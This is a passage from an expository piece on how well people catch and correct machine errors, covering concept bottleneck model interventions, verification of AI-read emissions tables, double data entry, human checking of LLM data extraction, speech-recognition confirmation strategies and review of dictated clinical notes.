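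*A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) shows that correcting the features a model reports can make its classifications worse. Most of the dataset's black terns have black underparts, but a few have white ones. An observer who truthfully reports white underparts on one of these birds pushes the model away from the right species. When Shin and colleagues used each photograph's own labels instead of the majority vote, correcting features in random order, or in order of the model's uncertainty, made bird identification worse.

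This finding probably damages the oracle results most, since a real user can only report what is in the picture. Some of the harm may come from annotators' mistakes in the original labels, but real users make mistakes too. The problem also extends far beyond two papers. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 123 papers on these models since 2020, of which 72 used the bird dataset.

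### Real users with sparrows and emails

In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) replaced the oracle with people in two online experiments. After exclusions, 342 people sorted photographs into the two sparrow species from the example above, and 363 others classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent with the help of six features, such as time pressure or a request to open an attachment.

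Each participant classified ten items without feedback. The experimenters chose the items so that the model was right on eight and wrong on two. Participants had one of four kinds of support: none, the model's label only, the label with the six features, or the label with features they could click to change. The participant gave the final answer in every condition. Even when the features were editable, participants could answer without touching them, so checking was optional rather than required, as it would be in a confirmation step.

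| Support | Emails | Sparrows | Sparrows, model right | Sparrows, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
| Label and features | 83% | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
| Label and editable features | 83% | 83% | 89% | 60% |

(The three approximate figures follow from the other sparrow columns and could be off by about five points.)

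With sparrows, both groups that saw features did significantly better than the unaided group, but the label-only group did not. The differences among the three aided groups were small enough to be due to chance. Letting people edit the features, rather than only view them, added one percentage point with sparrows and nothing with emails.

The model alone was right on 80% of the items by design, and the best groups reached only 83%. With sparrows, ideal corrections would have added up to 20 points, because the predictor labels every test image correctly when given the dataset's true features. That perfect score is partly an artefact, since the dataset gives all birds of a species the same features.

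The last two columns suggest that seeing the features made people readier to accept the model's correct sparrow labels but didn't clearly help them reject its wrong ones. When the model got a sparrow wrong, people did best with no help, although none of the differences in that column is statistically significant. The features did seem to help people catch the model's errors on emails. When the model was wrong, people who saw the features were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label. Perhaps a dubious feature is a useful warning when people already have a good idea what a fraudulent email looks like, but the experiment didn't test this.

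In the sparrow experiment, the researchers removed 38% of the people they recruited, mostly for failing attention checks, and two-thirds of those who failed were in the unaided group. The people left in that group were probably more attentive than average. If so, the table understates how much the aids helped.

### What people changed

Participants who could edit the model's features changed 33% of the sparrow features it had wrong and 5% of those it had right. For emails, the figures were 22% and 9%. As rough estimates of the detection and false correction rates, these give break-even error rates of about 13% for sparrow features and 29% for email features. If the encoder's error rate is lower than that, it is better not to have people edit its features, because they would introduce more errors than they fix.

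The precision and recall that Bogani and colleagues report for each feature imply that the encoder got roughly 38% of features wrong for the two sparrow species and 10% for the emails, across the test sets from which they drew their items. At those rates, people's edits would lower the error rate to about 29% for sparrows and raise it to about 16% for emails. The final answers are consistent with this. People were right on 88% of the sparrows for which they edited something and 79% of those for which they edited nothing. For emails, the figures were 82% and 83%.

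The fit is encouraging, but these numbers are uncertain for several reasons. The researchers picked sparrow photographs in which every feature was visible, and when the model's label was right, they found at most two errors among its six features. The encoder's error rate on those pictures was probably below 38%, which would leave a smaller margin over the break-even point. For emails, the "true" features are debatable. Two of the researchers labelled the items independently and agreed on 90% of the sparrow features but only 74% of the email features, so some of the false corrections in the email task may be reasonable disagreements about whether a message sounds urgent.

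Some edits were also experiments. The instructions invited participants to click a feature to see whether the label would change, and a second click restored the original value. An experimental click on a correct feature counts as a false correction even though it does no harm, so the break-even figures are probably too high. If half of the edits to correct sparrow features were experiments and all of the edits to wrong ones were meant as corrections, the false correction rate would be 2.5% and the break-even point about 7%.

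About a third of the participants who could edit never did (30 of 86 with sparrows and 31 of 87 with emails). Including them lowers the detection rate and the false correction rate by the same proportion, so it doesn't change the break-even point. Among people who did edit, the detection rate for sparrows was about 51% and the false correction rate was about 8%.

Editing did seem to keep wrong features from leading people to reject correct labels. When people could see the sparrow features but not change them, they tended to reject a correct label more often the more wrong features they saw. People who could edit the features showed no such tendency. The analysis was exploratory and the effect was small, but it is a reason not to show people mistakes they can't fix.

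### The 86% figure

When Bogani and colleagues left out the people who never edited, accuracy in the editable sparrow group rose from 83% to 86%. The improvement over the label-only group's 79% was barely significant (p = 0.049), and it supports their conclusion that users benefit if they engage with the features.

The label-only group still includes people who wouldn't have edited features if given the chance, and nobody can identify them. Judging by the averages, the non-editors scored about 77%. We would expect that if editing helps, but also if people who don't edit put less effort into identifying the birds.

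The researchers recognise the problem but doubt that self-selection explains the whole gain, because excluding the non-editors from the email experiment brought no comparable improvement. Their supplementary tables make this argument look weaker. In the email task, the editable group's odds of a right answer were 1.65 times those of the unaided group, and excluding the non-editors raised this ratio to 2.04. In the sparrow task, the same exclusion raised it from 1.98 to 2.69. So the email editors were also better classifiers, as self-selection would lead us to expect, even though editing an email had no measurable benefit for classifying that email.

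Editing may still have helped with the sparrows, where the difference between edited and unedited items was large. But people choose which items to edit as well as whether to edit at all. A cleaner experiment would let each person edit the features on a random half of their items, or require them to answer about every feature before moving on.

### Clinicians and card players

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier pair of experiments with specialists and laypeople. Twelve clinicians with dermatology expertise each classified ten photographs as malignant melanoma or seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. A model offered a diagnosis and a list of features such as "plaque" and "scale", each with a slider from absent to present. The model's diagnosis was correct for 70% of the photographs.

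The laypeople were 104 Blackjack players, mostly university staff and students. The model read the cards, reported features such as the value of the player's hand, and recommended a move. Some players had a model that recommended the best move 98.9% of the time. Others had one that did so 81.3% of the time, because the experimenters had trained it on aces and sevens with a different design. Only half of the players had sliders.

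As with the sparrows, many people didn't change the features. Seven of the 12 clinicians moved a slider at least once, as did 23 of the 52 players who had sliders. The clinicians averaged 78.3% correct, better than the model, but those who used the sliders scored about the same as those who didn't (78.6% and 78.0%). No group of clinicians worked without the model, so the study can't show whether it helped them.

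Edits by the clinicians, and by the Blackjack players with the weaker model, mostly made the list of features more accurate or left it as accurate as before. But the clinicians' edits tended to leave the model's diagnosis no better or make it worse. Only the weaker Blackjack model gave better answers after people edited its features.

Furby and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the features people think are important and those the model relies on. This could happen in the sparrow example if the predictor gave "plain sides" seven times the weight of any other feature. The score would start at −2.1, and correcting the striped chest would raise it only to −0.2, so the list would have one fewer error but the label would still be "Le Conte's". In the experiments, only 14 of the clinicians' 93 edits changed the model's diagnosis, and 29 of the players' 243 edits changed its recommended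 move.

A second reason, unrelated to how people think, is that the list of 22 features evidently leaves out much of what separates malignant from benign skin, and a predictor given only the list can't make up for what is missing. Even flawless corrections by clinicians could therefore have done little to improve the answers of a model like this. Shin and colleagues ran oracle corrections on the same collection of skin images, with 22 features as in the clinicians' version. After the oracle had replaced every feature with its true value, the average error was still about 29%. With three of the four training methods they tried, true values made the diagnosis worse. In simulated data from which Shin and colleagues hid half of the relevant features, about 13% of labels stayed wrong however many of the remaining features the oracle corrected.

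The better Blackjack model had the opposite problem, because it read 99.8% of the card features correctly and left almost nothing to fix. Even if players caught a third of its errors, as people did with sparrows, they would have to introduce errors into fewer than one in 1,500 correct features to avoid making the list worse. Their actual edits made the list less precise, partly because many were experiments. Furby and colleagues counted an edit as a correction if the person moved the slider once and pushed it nearly all the way to one end. By that standard, 48 of the clinicians' 93 edits and 83 of the players' 243 were corrections.

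Among players with the weaker model and plain sliders, those who edited chose the best move 84.3% of the time and those who didn't 75.7%. But each such group had only about 13 people, who again chose for themselves whether to edit. Across all players with sliders, the advantage of editing was not statistically significant.

The paper also suggests that editing helps clinicians judge how far to trust the model. On photographs they left unedited, clinicians agreed with the model 82% of the time, well above its 70% accuracy. On those they edited, they agreed with its original diagnosis only 66% of the time. But it seems at least as likely that clinicians moved the sliders when they already disagreed with the model.

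### Choosing which feature to ask about

Shin and colleagues estimate from the time annotators spent on the bird dataset that checking a feature takes about 0.7 seconds, or 78 seconds for all 112 features of one photograph. With selective checking, the user would check only a few features, but the algorithm has to choose them without knowing which are wrong.

One simple rule is to ask first about the feature the encoder is least certain about. In the bird task, an oracle needed 43 corrections per photograph to halve the model's error when it corrected features in random order, but 12 when it started with the most uncertain ones. At 0.7 seconds per correction, that reduces a person's time per photograph from 30 seconds to about eight.

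In the sparrow example, this rule would start with the crested head, whose value is +0.1, and leave the striped chest until last, because the encoder is most confident about its worst mistake. The rule would still correct the label. When the user confirms that the head is crested, its value goes from +0.1 to +1, the score rises to 0.6, and the model switches to Savannah with a probability of 65%. The mistake about the chest stays on the list, which does no harm if only the species matters but would matter in a medical report, where somebody may later rely on the individual findings.

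Another rule favours features that could change the label. The algorithm sets a feature to "present" and then to "absent", runs the predictor each time, and measures how far the label probabilities move, giving more weight to the more likely value. Testing all 112 bird features takes 226 runs of the predictor, or about seven milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the time a person takes to answer one question. On the skin images, this rule beat the uncertainty rule, but neither improved on random order nearly as much as it did on the bird images.

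Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, combine both considerations with a price. Each feature gets the score

α × uncertainty + β × influence on the label − γ × price

where the designers tune the three weights on past cases. The algorithm asks about the feature with the highest score, updates the label, and repeats until it has spent its budget. For chest X-rays, after consulting specialists, the researchers set the price at 1 for features that anyone can recognise, 3 for moderately difficult ones and 10 for the hardest. How much this gains is unclear, since the paper puts the benefit of five well-chosen questions at 5–10% in its summary and at 20–25% in its results section, against somewhat different rivals.

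The price in this formula affects which question comes next, but not whether to ask another, because the algorithm continues until the budget runs out. Lonkar's rule for receipts, that a check must avoid more loss than it costs, would give it a stopping point. Shin and colleagues found that a fixed number of corrections usually helped more when the algorithm could concentrate them on the hard photographs in a batch than when it divided them equally among the photographs.

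Skirzyński and colleagues propose a measure called *work saved*, which is the share of cases a model handles alone minus the average share of features that people have to check. The model handles a case alone if it is confident enough to meet a set accuracy target, and otherwise passes it to a person. One of their test tasks is to validate Sudoku boards, where the 27 features are whether each row, column and block contains every digit once. Suppose a model can handle 20% of boards alone, and 40% after people check two features on each of the remaining boards. People then check an average of 80% × 2/27, or about 6%, of the features, so the work saved rises from 20% to 34%.

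Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, make the predictor's reasoning easier to follow by training a small set of decision trees to imitate it. They then ask about the combinations of features that best separate the competing labels. In one of their examples, a model gave a four-star restaurant review five stars because it had wrongly detected a comment about the customer's expectations. The trees put that feature in the first group to check, and one round of correction fixed the rating. For the text tasks, three doctoral students supplied the true features by hand, but only for cases the model had got wrong, so the test can't show how often corrections would change a right label to a wrong one.

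### When the person may be wrong

All of these algorithms treat the answers they get as true, but they tend to select the features for which a true answer is least likely. Chauhan and colleagues illustrate their method with a photograph of a bird whose under-tail is in shadow and whose wings are closed. A fixed list of questions includes unnecessary ones about the bill, which is plainly visible, while their algorithm selects the colour under the tail and the shape of the wings. An oracle can look these up, but a person with only the same photograph has no more information about them than the encoder. That person would need another source, such as a second photograph or, for a medical image, the patient in the room.

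A person correcting the features needs a way to answer "can't tell", and that answer should leave the encoder's value unchanged, because a wing hidden in the photograph may still be black. Researchers in this area commonly record a feature that isn't visible as absent. Shin and colleagues tried this on photographs for which the encoder had every feature right, so corrections should have changed nothing. The error rate rose to more than seven times its starting level.

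Pugnana and colleagues published a 2025 paper on models that learn when to defer a feature to an expert who may be inaccurate. The sparrow results show why a model should sometimes not defer to a person. Suppose an encoder is 90% confident about each of 1,000 features and its confidence is accurate, so that 100 are wrong. At the rates Bogani and colleagues measured, people would change 33 of the wrong features and 45 of the 900 right ones, so most of the changes would be mistakes. If the encoder were only 70% confident, people would change 99 of the 300 wrong features and 35 of the 700 right ones, so asking them would be worthwhile because most of the changes would be corrections.

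That calculation uses the same pair of rates for every feature, but people are surely better at spotting a white throat than a slightly crested head. To choose its questions well, a system would need separate rates for each feature, measured on photographs with known answers, much as airports test their screeners with planted threats. The rates would also need to be measured on difficult photographs, because those are the ones the system will ask about.

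## Checking figures that an AI has read from tables

Editing was optional in the sparrow and card experiments, and many people never did it. Beck and colleagues instead required people to judge every item. They showed 2,784 people tables from company reports, along with greenhouse gas figures presented as an AI's readings, and asked whether the figures had been read correctly. The researchers wrote these readings themselves and planted errors in some of them, imitating mistakes that language models had made on similar tables.

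### What the participants saw

One screen asked: "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI. Is this correct?" Below the question was a table of emissions for Jelmoli, a Swiss department store. These are two of its rows:

| | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| CO2 emissions | 869 | 533 |
| Scope 3 emissions | 869 | 533 |

The participant clicked "Correct" or "Incorrect". The figure 533 matches the cell for Scope 3 in 2020, but participants also had to decide whether the number in that cell was the one the question asked for. Rules at the bottom of the screen required a value to cover the whole company, be an absolute amount in tonnes, and fit the definition of its scope. Scope 1 is a company's direct emissions, Scope 2 comes from the electricity it buys, and Scope 3 covers other indirect emissions, such as business travel.

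Each participant judged an AI's readings of ten tables. The first three readings were either all right or all wrong, depending on the participant's group. The other seven, four wrong and three right, came in random order, and only these counted towards the results. Accepting all seven would have scored 43%, and rejecting all seven 57%. Participants scored about 67% on average.

### Wrong digits and wrong definitions

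People caught 82% of readings with an altered digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong cell, such as the figure for another year. They caught only 31% of errors that required understanding the definitions to spot.

They did even worse on a table from BlackBerry, where only 21% accepted the AI's correct reading. A company can calculate its Scope 2 emissions from the average mix of the local grid or from the electricity contracts it has bought, and the BlackBerry figure looked wrong to people who didn't know the difference.

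These figures allow a rough estimate of the two rates. If each kind of error appeared once among the four wrong readings, the detection rate was about 67%. An overall score of 67% then implies that people rejected about a third of the correct readings. Most of those rejections were on the BlackBerry table, and the false correction rate on the other two correct tables was about 10%. Without BlackBerry, the break-even error rate is still about 13%. At the same rates, people who overwrote the figures of an AI that was wrong 5% of the time would raise its error rate to about 11%.

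Participants averaged 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 seconds on each of the others. They may have become quicker with practice, but the same three tables always came first, so those may have taken longer to read. At 48 seconds a table, participants spent about two minutes checking for each error they caught. If only 5% of the readings had been wrong, they would have spent about 24 minutes for each error caught.

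People spent almost exactly as long on wrong readings as on right ones (54 and 55 seconds), and as long on incorrect verdicts as on correct ones. A manager could not have used these averages to spot careless verdicts. After adjusting for other characteristics, however, Beck and colleagues found that people who spent longer on the whole task caught more errors but also rejected more correct readings.

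### Having to type the right value

Half of the participants had to type the right value whenever they rejected a reading. The others only had to click "Incorrect".

The people who had to type rejected fewer readings, so they let more errors through but also left more correct readings alone. They were slightly more accurate in the raw comparison, at 68% against 66% (p = 0.028), but a regression that adjusted for demographics, attitudes to AI and time spent showed no difference in accuracy. Beck and colleagues published the study in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in April 2026. Its abstract reports fewer corrections and more accepted errors, but does not report a fall in accuracy.

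The simplest explanation is that the extra effort made people less willing to object. But typing a correction could also have improved their judgement, because someone who suspects an error has to look for a better number and may find that there isn't one. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It also scored only the verdict, so a participant who rejected a wrong reading and typed another wrong number still counted as having caught the error.

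The effect of required typing on accuracy depends on how often the machine is wrong. Suppose typing lowers the detection rate by three percentage points. With four wrong readings and three right ones, the false correction rate must fall by four points to keep accuracy the same. If the machine is wrong only 5% of the time, the same two changes raise accuracy by about 3.7 points, because correct readings far outnumber errors. So although the typing requirement made people catch fewer errors in the experiment, it could improve the final output of an accurate system.

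That doesn't hold if a miss is far worse than a false alarm. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the readings and another correct the ones the first group rejects, so that nobody can avoid work by saying "Correct". This should flag more doubtful readings, but it would also raise more false alarms, which the second group would have to recognise instead of replacing a correct figure.

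### Bonuses, first impressions and attitudes

The accuracy of the first three readings made no meaningful difference to how people judged the next seven. This is evidence against the idea that a first impression of an AI lasts, but it is weak evidence about complacency because the whole task took only about nine minutes. In the 1993 gauge experiment, the difference between steady and varying automation appeared after about 20 minutes.

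Half of the participants could earn a bonus of £0.75, on top of their £1.95 payment, if their accuracy was in the top 10%. The bonus made no meaningful difference either. The average participant had a one-in-ten chance of winning it, which made it worth only 7.5 pence, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of larger bonuses. Beck and colleagues also suggest that people were already doing their best and that the tables were too hard for extra effort to help. That would explain the BlackBerry result, since a bonus doesn't help people who don't know the definition they need.

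Attitudes to AI mattered more. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered six questions about AI and automation in a survey that seemed unrelated. Those with more favourable views accepted more wrong readings and were less accurate. Beck and colleagues call attitudes the strongest predictor of performance, ahead of demographics.

Sceptics may not be better checkers in general. They also rejected more correct readings, and more than half of the readings in the experiment were wrong, which favoured people who were readier to reject. For example, using invented rates, a sceptic might catch 75% of errors and reject 20% of correct readings, while an enthusiast catches 60% and rejects 8%. The sceptic would be more accurate in this experiment, at 77% against 74%. If the AI were wrong only 5% of the time, the enthusiast would be more accurate, at 90% against 80%. Overall accuracy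 therefore doesn't show whether sceptics are better at telling wrong readings from correct ones or are only readier to reject.

The experiment also had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show whether people would have done better reading the tables themselves.

### Checking a number or typing it again

Researchers who type paper forms into computers have long faced a similar choice between two ways of checking for errors. In *visual checking*, a person compares the entries on the screen with the paper. In *double entry*, someone types everything a second time, the computer lists the fields where the two versions differ, and a person checks those against the paper.

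Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, had 195 students enter 30 data sheets each. Those who checked their work visually left about 30 times as many errors as those who used double entry. The visual checkers did not do significantly better than students who typed the data once without checking it. The errors left two-thirds of the visual checkers with a wrong value for coefficient alpha, a standard measure of how consistently a questionnaire's items go together.

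Those students were looking for slips in their own typing, which may be unusually hard to see. *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods* (Barchard, Freeman and colleagues, 2019) is a closer parallel to checking a machine, because it asked 412 students to find and correct errors that the researchers had planted in 20 data sheets. Double entry was again substantially more accurate than visual checking, and also more accurate than reading the data aloud, alone or with a partner. Reading aloud alone was faster than double entry and did better than visual checking on one type of data.

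Double entry works because a computer compares the two versions, so nobody has to notice that two numbers differ. Bainbridge objected that plant operators can write down instrument readings without taking them in, but a typist who does the same can still expose an error. People still have to resolve the mismatches the computer reports, and this was the weak point. Whenever students using double entry left an error, they had made the two versions match each other but not the paper, sometimes by introducing a new error. Barchard and colleagues suggest having a new person resolve the mismatches.

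The advantage of double entry looks smaller outside the laboratory. Garza, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Error Rates of Data Processing Methods in Clinical Research*, pooled error rates from studies published between 1978 and 2008 and found about 29 errors per 10,000 fields with single entry and 14 with double entry. If two typists made errors independently, both would get the same field wrong less than once in 100,000 fields, so coincidence can't explain most of the remaining errors. Likely causes are mismatches that were resolved incorrectly and handwriting that misled both typists. The two pooled rates also come from largely different studies, and Garza and colleagues warn that the method of counting errors can alone change a rate by a factor of two or more.

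If we take the error rates at face value, a second round of typing removes 15 errors per 10,000 fields. If each field takes three seconds (a figure made up for illustration), the second round takes over eight hours, or about 33 minutes per error removed.

Scanned forms had about 74 errors per 10,000 fields, but this estimate rests on few studies and could plausibly be anywhere from 21 to 160. There were too few studies to compare scans that people had checked with scans they hadn't. Garza and colleagues doubt that checking scans by eye works as well as programming the computer to flag suspicious values, because inspectors in other kinds of work have error rates of 16% to 30%. The people checking emissions tables missed errors at rates in the same range, 18% for altered digits and about 23% for values from the wrong cell.

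### When two people make the same mistake

Double work helps much less when people extract information from research articles. For a systematic review, which combines the results of many studies, researchers fill in a long form about each study. In *Data Abstraction Assistant, a new tool, saves time without compromising the accuracy*, Saldanha, Smith and colleagues had 26 pairs of people do this in different ways. Sometimes one person filled in the form and the other verified it, and sometimes both filled it in independently and then settled their differences.

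The error rate was 17% for both verification and independent work. Verification took about 90 minutes per study, while independent work took 142. The trial's final analysis found a slightly lower error rate for independent work, 15% compared with 16%, but it still took about an hour longer.

In a third version, software linked each entry to its source passage. This is close to showing a crop of the receipt beside the total. The links didn't reduce errors, and the error rate with them was 18%. One likely reason is that the trial counted missing information as an error, and a missing entry has no passage to link to.

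The emissions tables help to explain why repeating the work is very effective for typing but much less so for articles. Two participants chosen at random and given the same reading would both miss an altered digit only 3% of the time, but would both miss a breach of one of the definitions 48% of the time. On the BlackBerry table, both would wrongly reject the correct figure 62% of the time and both would accept it only 4% of the time. Asking for a third opinion only when two people disagreed would therefore leave most of the BlackBerry mistakes undetected.

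Having two people work independently is a good way to catch slips, because they rarely make the same one. But people who lack the same piece of knowledge will often make the same mistake, and then a clearer rule or one specialist helps more than a second person.

### People checking language models

*Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model* (Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison with a language model, followed six systematic reviews in progress. For each of 63 studies, one team extracted the data without AI, and on another team a person checked the data that Anthropic's model Claude had extracted. The versions of Claude dated from 2023 and 2024, so their error rates are weak evidence about current models.

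*A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* reports a pilot in which two medical researchers each did 360 extraction tasks and had a model's output to check in half of those tasks. *Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System in Evidence Reviews* reports an experiment in which participants extracted data from articles on emerging infectious diseases.

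| | Errors, checking a model | Errors, no model | Time, checking a model | Time, no model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six systematic reviews | 9.0% | 11.0% | 84 min per study | 125 min per study |
| Pilot with two researchers | 15% | 20% | 83 s per task | 114 s per task |
| Infectious-disease articles | 0 of 9 | 0 of 11 | 27.5 min | 34.5 min |

The results in the last row are too few to show much. The time saving was not statistically significant, and nine correct extractions out of nine are compatible with a true error rate as high as 28%. The first row is much stronger evidence that checking a model can save time without making the data worse, although the researchers found it hard to track time consistently. *Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* (Gartlehner, 2025) also reports that checking the model was quicker in five of the six reviews, but that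 the median time rose from 60 minutes to 85 in the review of nerve blocks.

The improvement was mostly in less serious errors. Major errors, which could lead to wrong conclusions if uncorrected, affected 2.5% of items with the model and 2.7% without it. Fabricated data made up 0.8% of items with the model and 0.5% without it, so reviewers evidently missed some of it.

More than half of the errors that remained after people checked the model's output were missing data. A reviewer can check a number that the model found by looking at one place in the article, but confirming that the article doesn't report a number means searching all of it, which is most of the work that the model was supposed to save. A reviewer in a hurry will do only the first kind of check.

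None of this shows how much the checking contributed, because the six-review study compared two processes that both relied on people. In an earlier test described by Gartlehner, Claude working alone got 154 of 160 items right, or 96.3%. That is higher than the 91% for the model and reviewer together, but the earlier test used only ten articles, chosen for convenience, and 16 kinds of data, so it doesn't show that the reviewers lowered accuracy.

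The 91% and 89% may also be too high. Adjudicators went back to the articles when the two processes disagreed, and corrected the answer key if the human team had been wrong. If both had made the same mistake, nobody would have gone back to the article, and the mistake would have counted as correct.

A model can also serve as the second typist in double entry. Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues propose in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction* that a person and an AI extract the data separately and a second person settle the differences. The first person never sees the AI's answer, so it can't sway them. In their tests, two AI tools scored between 88.8% and 92.2% on measures of correctness and completeness, and made up about 4% of the data they extracted. A person working independently is unlikely to invent the same values, so comparing the two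 extractions should expose most of them.

A large Brazilian health survey used a similar check with a much simpler machine, a scanner. *A Nationwide Evaluation of the Prevalence of Human Papillomavirus in Brazil* describes how health workers typed in the questionnaires and a scanner read the same forms. The scanning software passed answers it couldn't recognise to a person, and staff settled disagreements between the two versions by checking the paper forms. At the first comparison, the versions differed on 2.67% of answers, so staff had to look up about one answer in 37.

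Checking data from research articles would take far more work. In the six systematic reviews, the human team's data differed from the data produced by the model and its reviewer on nearly 23% of items. At that rate, a form with 121 items, the median length in the trial by Saldanha and colleagues, would have about 28 disagreements, and someone would have to go back to the article to settle each one.

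## Confirming what a speech recogniser heard

Unlike a figure in a table, a caller's spoken word can't be consulted again, so a telephone system can only check its guess by repeating it to the caller. Every check makes the call longer.

### Three ways to handle a guess

Suppose a flight booking system asks a caller for the destination, day and time in turn, and the recogniser's best guess at the first answer is "Boston". With *explicit confirmation*, the system asks "Did you say Boston?" before moving on. With *implicit confirmation*, it includes the guess in the next question, "Flying to Boston. On what day?", and assumes the guess is right unless the caller corrects it. With no confirmation, it asks only "On what day?", and the caller doesn't find out what it heard until it offers a flight.

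Explicit confirmation is a full confirmation step because the system waits for the caller to answer before continuing. Implicit confirmation is closer to monitoring, since the conversation moves on unless the caller objects.

The table shows how many times either side speaks before the system offers the right flight. The counts are for a caller who notices every mistake and a recogniser that gets the word right the second time. Without confirmation, the system offers a flight to Austin, the caller objects, and the questions start again.

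| | Everything heard correctly | "Boston" misheard as "Austin" |
|---|---|---|
| No confirmation | 6 turns | 14 turns |
| Implicit confirmation | 6 | 8 |
| One explicit question about all three answers | 8 | 10 |
| An explicit question after every answer | 12 | 14 |

Implicit confirmation looks best here only because of the assumption that callers notice every error. If the software mishears "Boston" as "Austin" and replies "Flying to Austin. On what day?", a caller who answers "Friday" has accepted the wrong city. A caller who says "No, Boston" is naming a city in reply to a question about the day, which makes the correction harder to recognise. After "Did you say Austin?", a plain "no" is enough to reject the error.

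Speech recognisers often dropped sounds like "mm-hm" and "uh-uh" or got them wrong in research by Tran and colleagues, although these sounds can be a speaker's whole yes or no answer. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026) cites the research in its review of speech technology in clinics.

### Two thresholds

Recognisers usually attach a confidence score between 0 and 1 to each guess. If the scores are well calibrated, guesses that score 0.9 are right nine times in ten. Two thresholds on this score are enough to choose among the three strategies, and they should be set so that a check prevents more loss than it causes.

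To take invented figures, suppose a wrong city wastes 60 seconds if nobody catches it before the flight offer. An explicit question takes four seconds and catches every error. Repeating the city inside the next question takes one second and catches half of them. If e is the chance that the guess is wrong, and we ignore the moment it takes to correct a mistake, the expected cost in seconds is

- 60e with no confirmation
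- 1 + 30e with implicit confirmation
- 4 with explicit confirmation

No confirmation is most efficient when e is below 3.3%, implicit confirmation from 3.3% to 10%, and explicit confirmation above 10%. These thresholds correspond to scores of about 0.97 and 0.90. If the recogniser hears "Boston" with a score of 0.95, the system says "Flying to Boston. On what day?" If the score is 0.70, it asks "Did you say Boston?" When the score is very low, designers usually have the system ask the caller to repeat the answer, because the guess is probably wrong and asking the caller to confirm it would waste a turn.

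If a wrong city wasted ten minutes, the thresholds would rise to about 0.997 and 0.99, and the system would ask an explicit question after nearly every guess. This is why a voice assistant can sensibly play a requested song at once but read back an order before placing it. A wrong song wastes a few seconds, and the listener can hear that it's wrong.

### What callers do about a wrong guess

The classic experiments date from when companies were first putting recognisers on telephone lines. In 1995, Morena Danieli and Elisabetta Gerbino compared two versions of an Italian train-timetable service, one with explicit confirmation and one with implicit confirmation. More calls succeeded with explicit confirmation, and callers spent less effort correcting errors, but conversations were roughly half as long with implicit confirmation. Which version is better depends on how bad a failed call is.

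In 2005, Dan Bohus and Alexander Rudnicky studied how people responded to recognition errors in a telephone system for reserving conference rooms. When the system asked people directly to confirm a wrong value, they almost never said yes. When it included the wrong value in its next question instead, they failed to correct it about half the time.

The 50% figure is not a detection rate, because people chose to leave some of the errors uncorrected. They corrected nearly all the errors that affected their assigned task, and most of those they let pass made no difference to it. The participants were working from scenarios that the experimenters had written, and it's hard to know whether someone booking a real trip would be more careful or more distracted.

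A system can also change its confirmation strategy during a call. Diane Litman and Shimei Pan built a train-schedule service that began without confirmation and moved to implicit and then explicit confirmation when there were signs of recognition trouble. People completed their tasks more successfully with it than with a version that never asked for confirmation, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from adapting rather than from confirming at all.

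Recognisers now make far fewer mistakes, so more guesses clear the upper threshold and callers hear fewer questions. O'Kane and colleagues describe a test of ten systems on narrated orthodontic records, in which the best commercial product got 5.4% of words wrong, compared with the usual benchmark of about 6% for professional human transcribers. But one of the ten systems changed an instruction to wear a facemask for at least 16 hours a day into at least ten minutes. Average word error rates don't reflect how serious such a mistake is, because they count every wrong or missing word equally.

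### Two reviewers of dictated notes

Many hospitals still process doctors' dictated notes with a speech recogniser followed by two human checks. Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, followed 217 notes by 144 doctors at two US health care organisations through each stage. They replayed each recording at different speeds to make their own transcript, then compared each version of the note with that transcript.

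| | Recogniser's text | After the transcriptionist | After the doctor signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 8,161 | 461 | 328 |
| Errors per 100 words | 7.4 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Clinically significant errors | 468 | 41 | 21 |
| Notes with a clinically significant error | 63.6% | 14.7% | 7.8% |

An error was clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone read the note and so affect the patient's care. In one case, "inadequate evaluation to exclude neoplasia" became "adequate evaluation to exclude neoplasia".

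The transcriptionists removed 94% of the errors they received, and the doctors removed 29% of those that remained. Both figures are net of any new mistakes, such as typing slips. The error rate fell from 7.4% to 0.3% over the two reviews, and nearly all of that reduction came from the transcriptionists. Of the 447 clinically significant errors that disappeared between the first version and the last, the transcriptionists removed 427 and the doctors removed 20.

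The two groups also checked different text, so the results don't show that transcriptionists are three times as good at spotting errors. The transcriptionists' text had a mistake about every 14 words, and many were as plain as "neck veins are evaluated" for "follow up in 3 to 5 d". The doctors' text had only one in about 240 words, and a professional had already missed those. If the doctors had gone first, they would surely have caught many of the obvious errors too.

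The two groups also worked with different evidence. Transcriptionists are professional editors who work from the recording and mark any passage they can't make out. Doctors get the edited text later, and Zhou and colleagues don't report whether they could or did replay the audio. Half of the notes waited more than 23 hours for a signature, and one waited 146 days. The study calls this delay "physician review time", but it doesn't measure how long doctors spent reading. Unlike transcriptionists, doctors know the patient, which may explain why they removed about half of the clinically significant errors that reached them but only 27% of the others, although the first figure is based on only 41 errors.

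Doctors also did much better on some notes than on others. They removed 59% of the remaining errors from office notes, but only 16% from discharge summaries and 19% from operative notes. (One table in the study lists 239 errors in the edited office notes and another lists 128. Only 128 fits the study's total, so the 59% uses that.)

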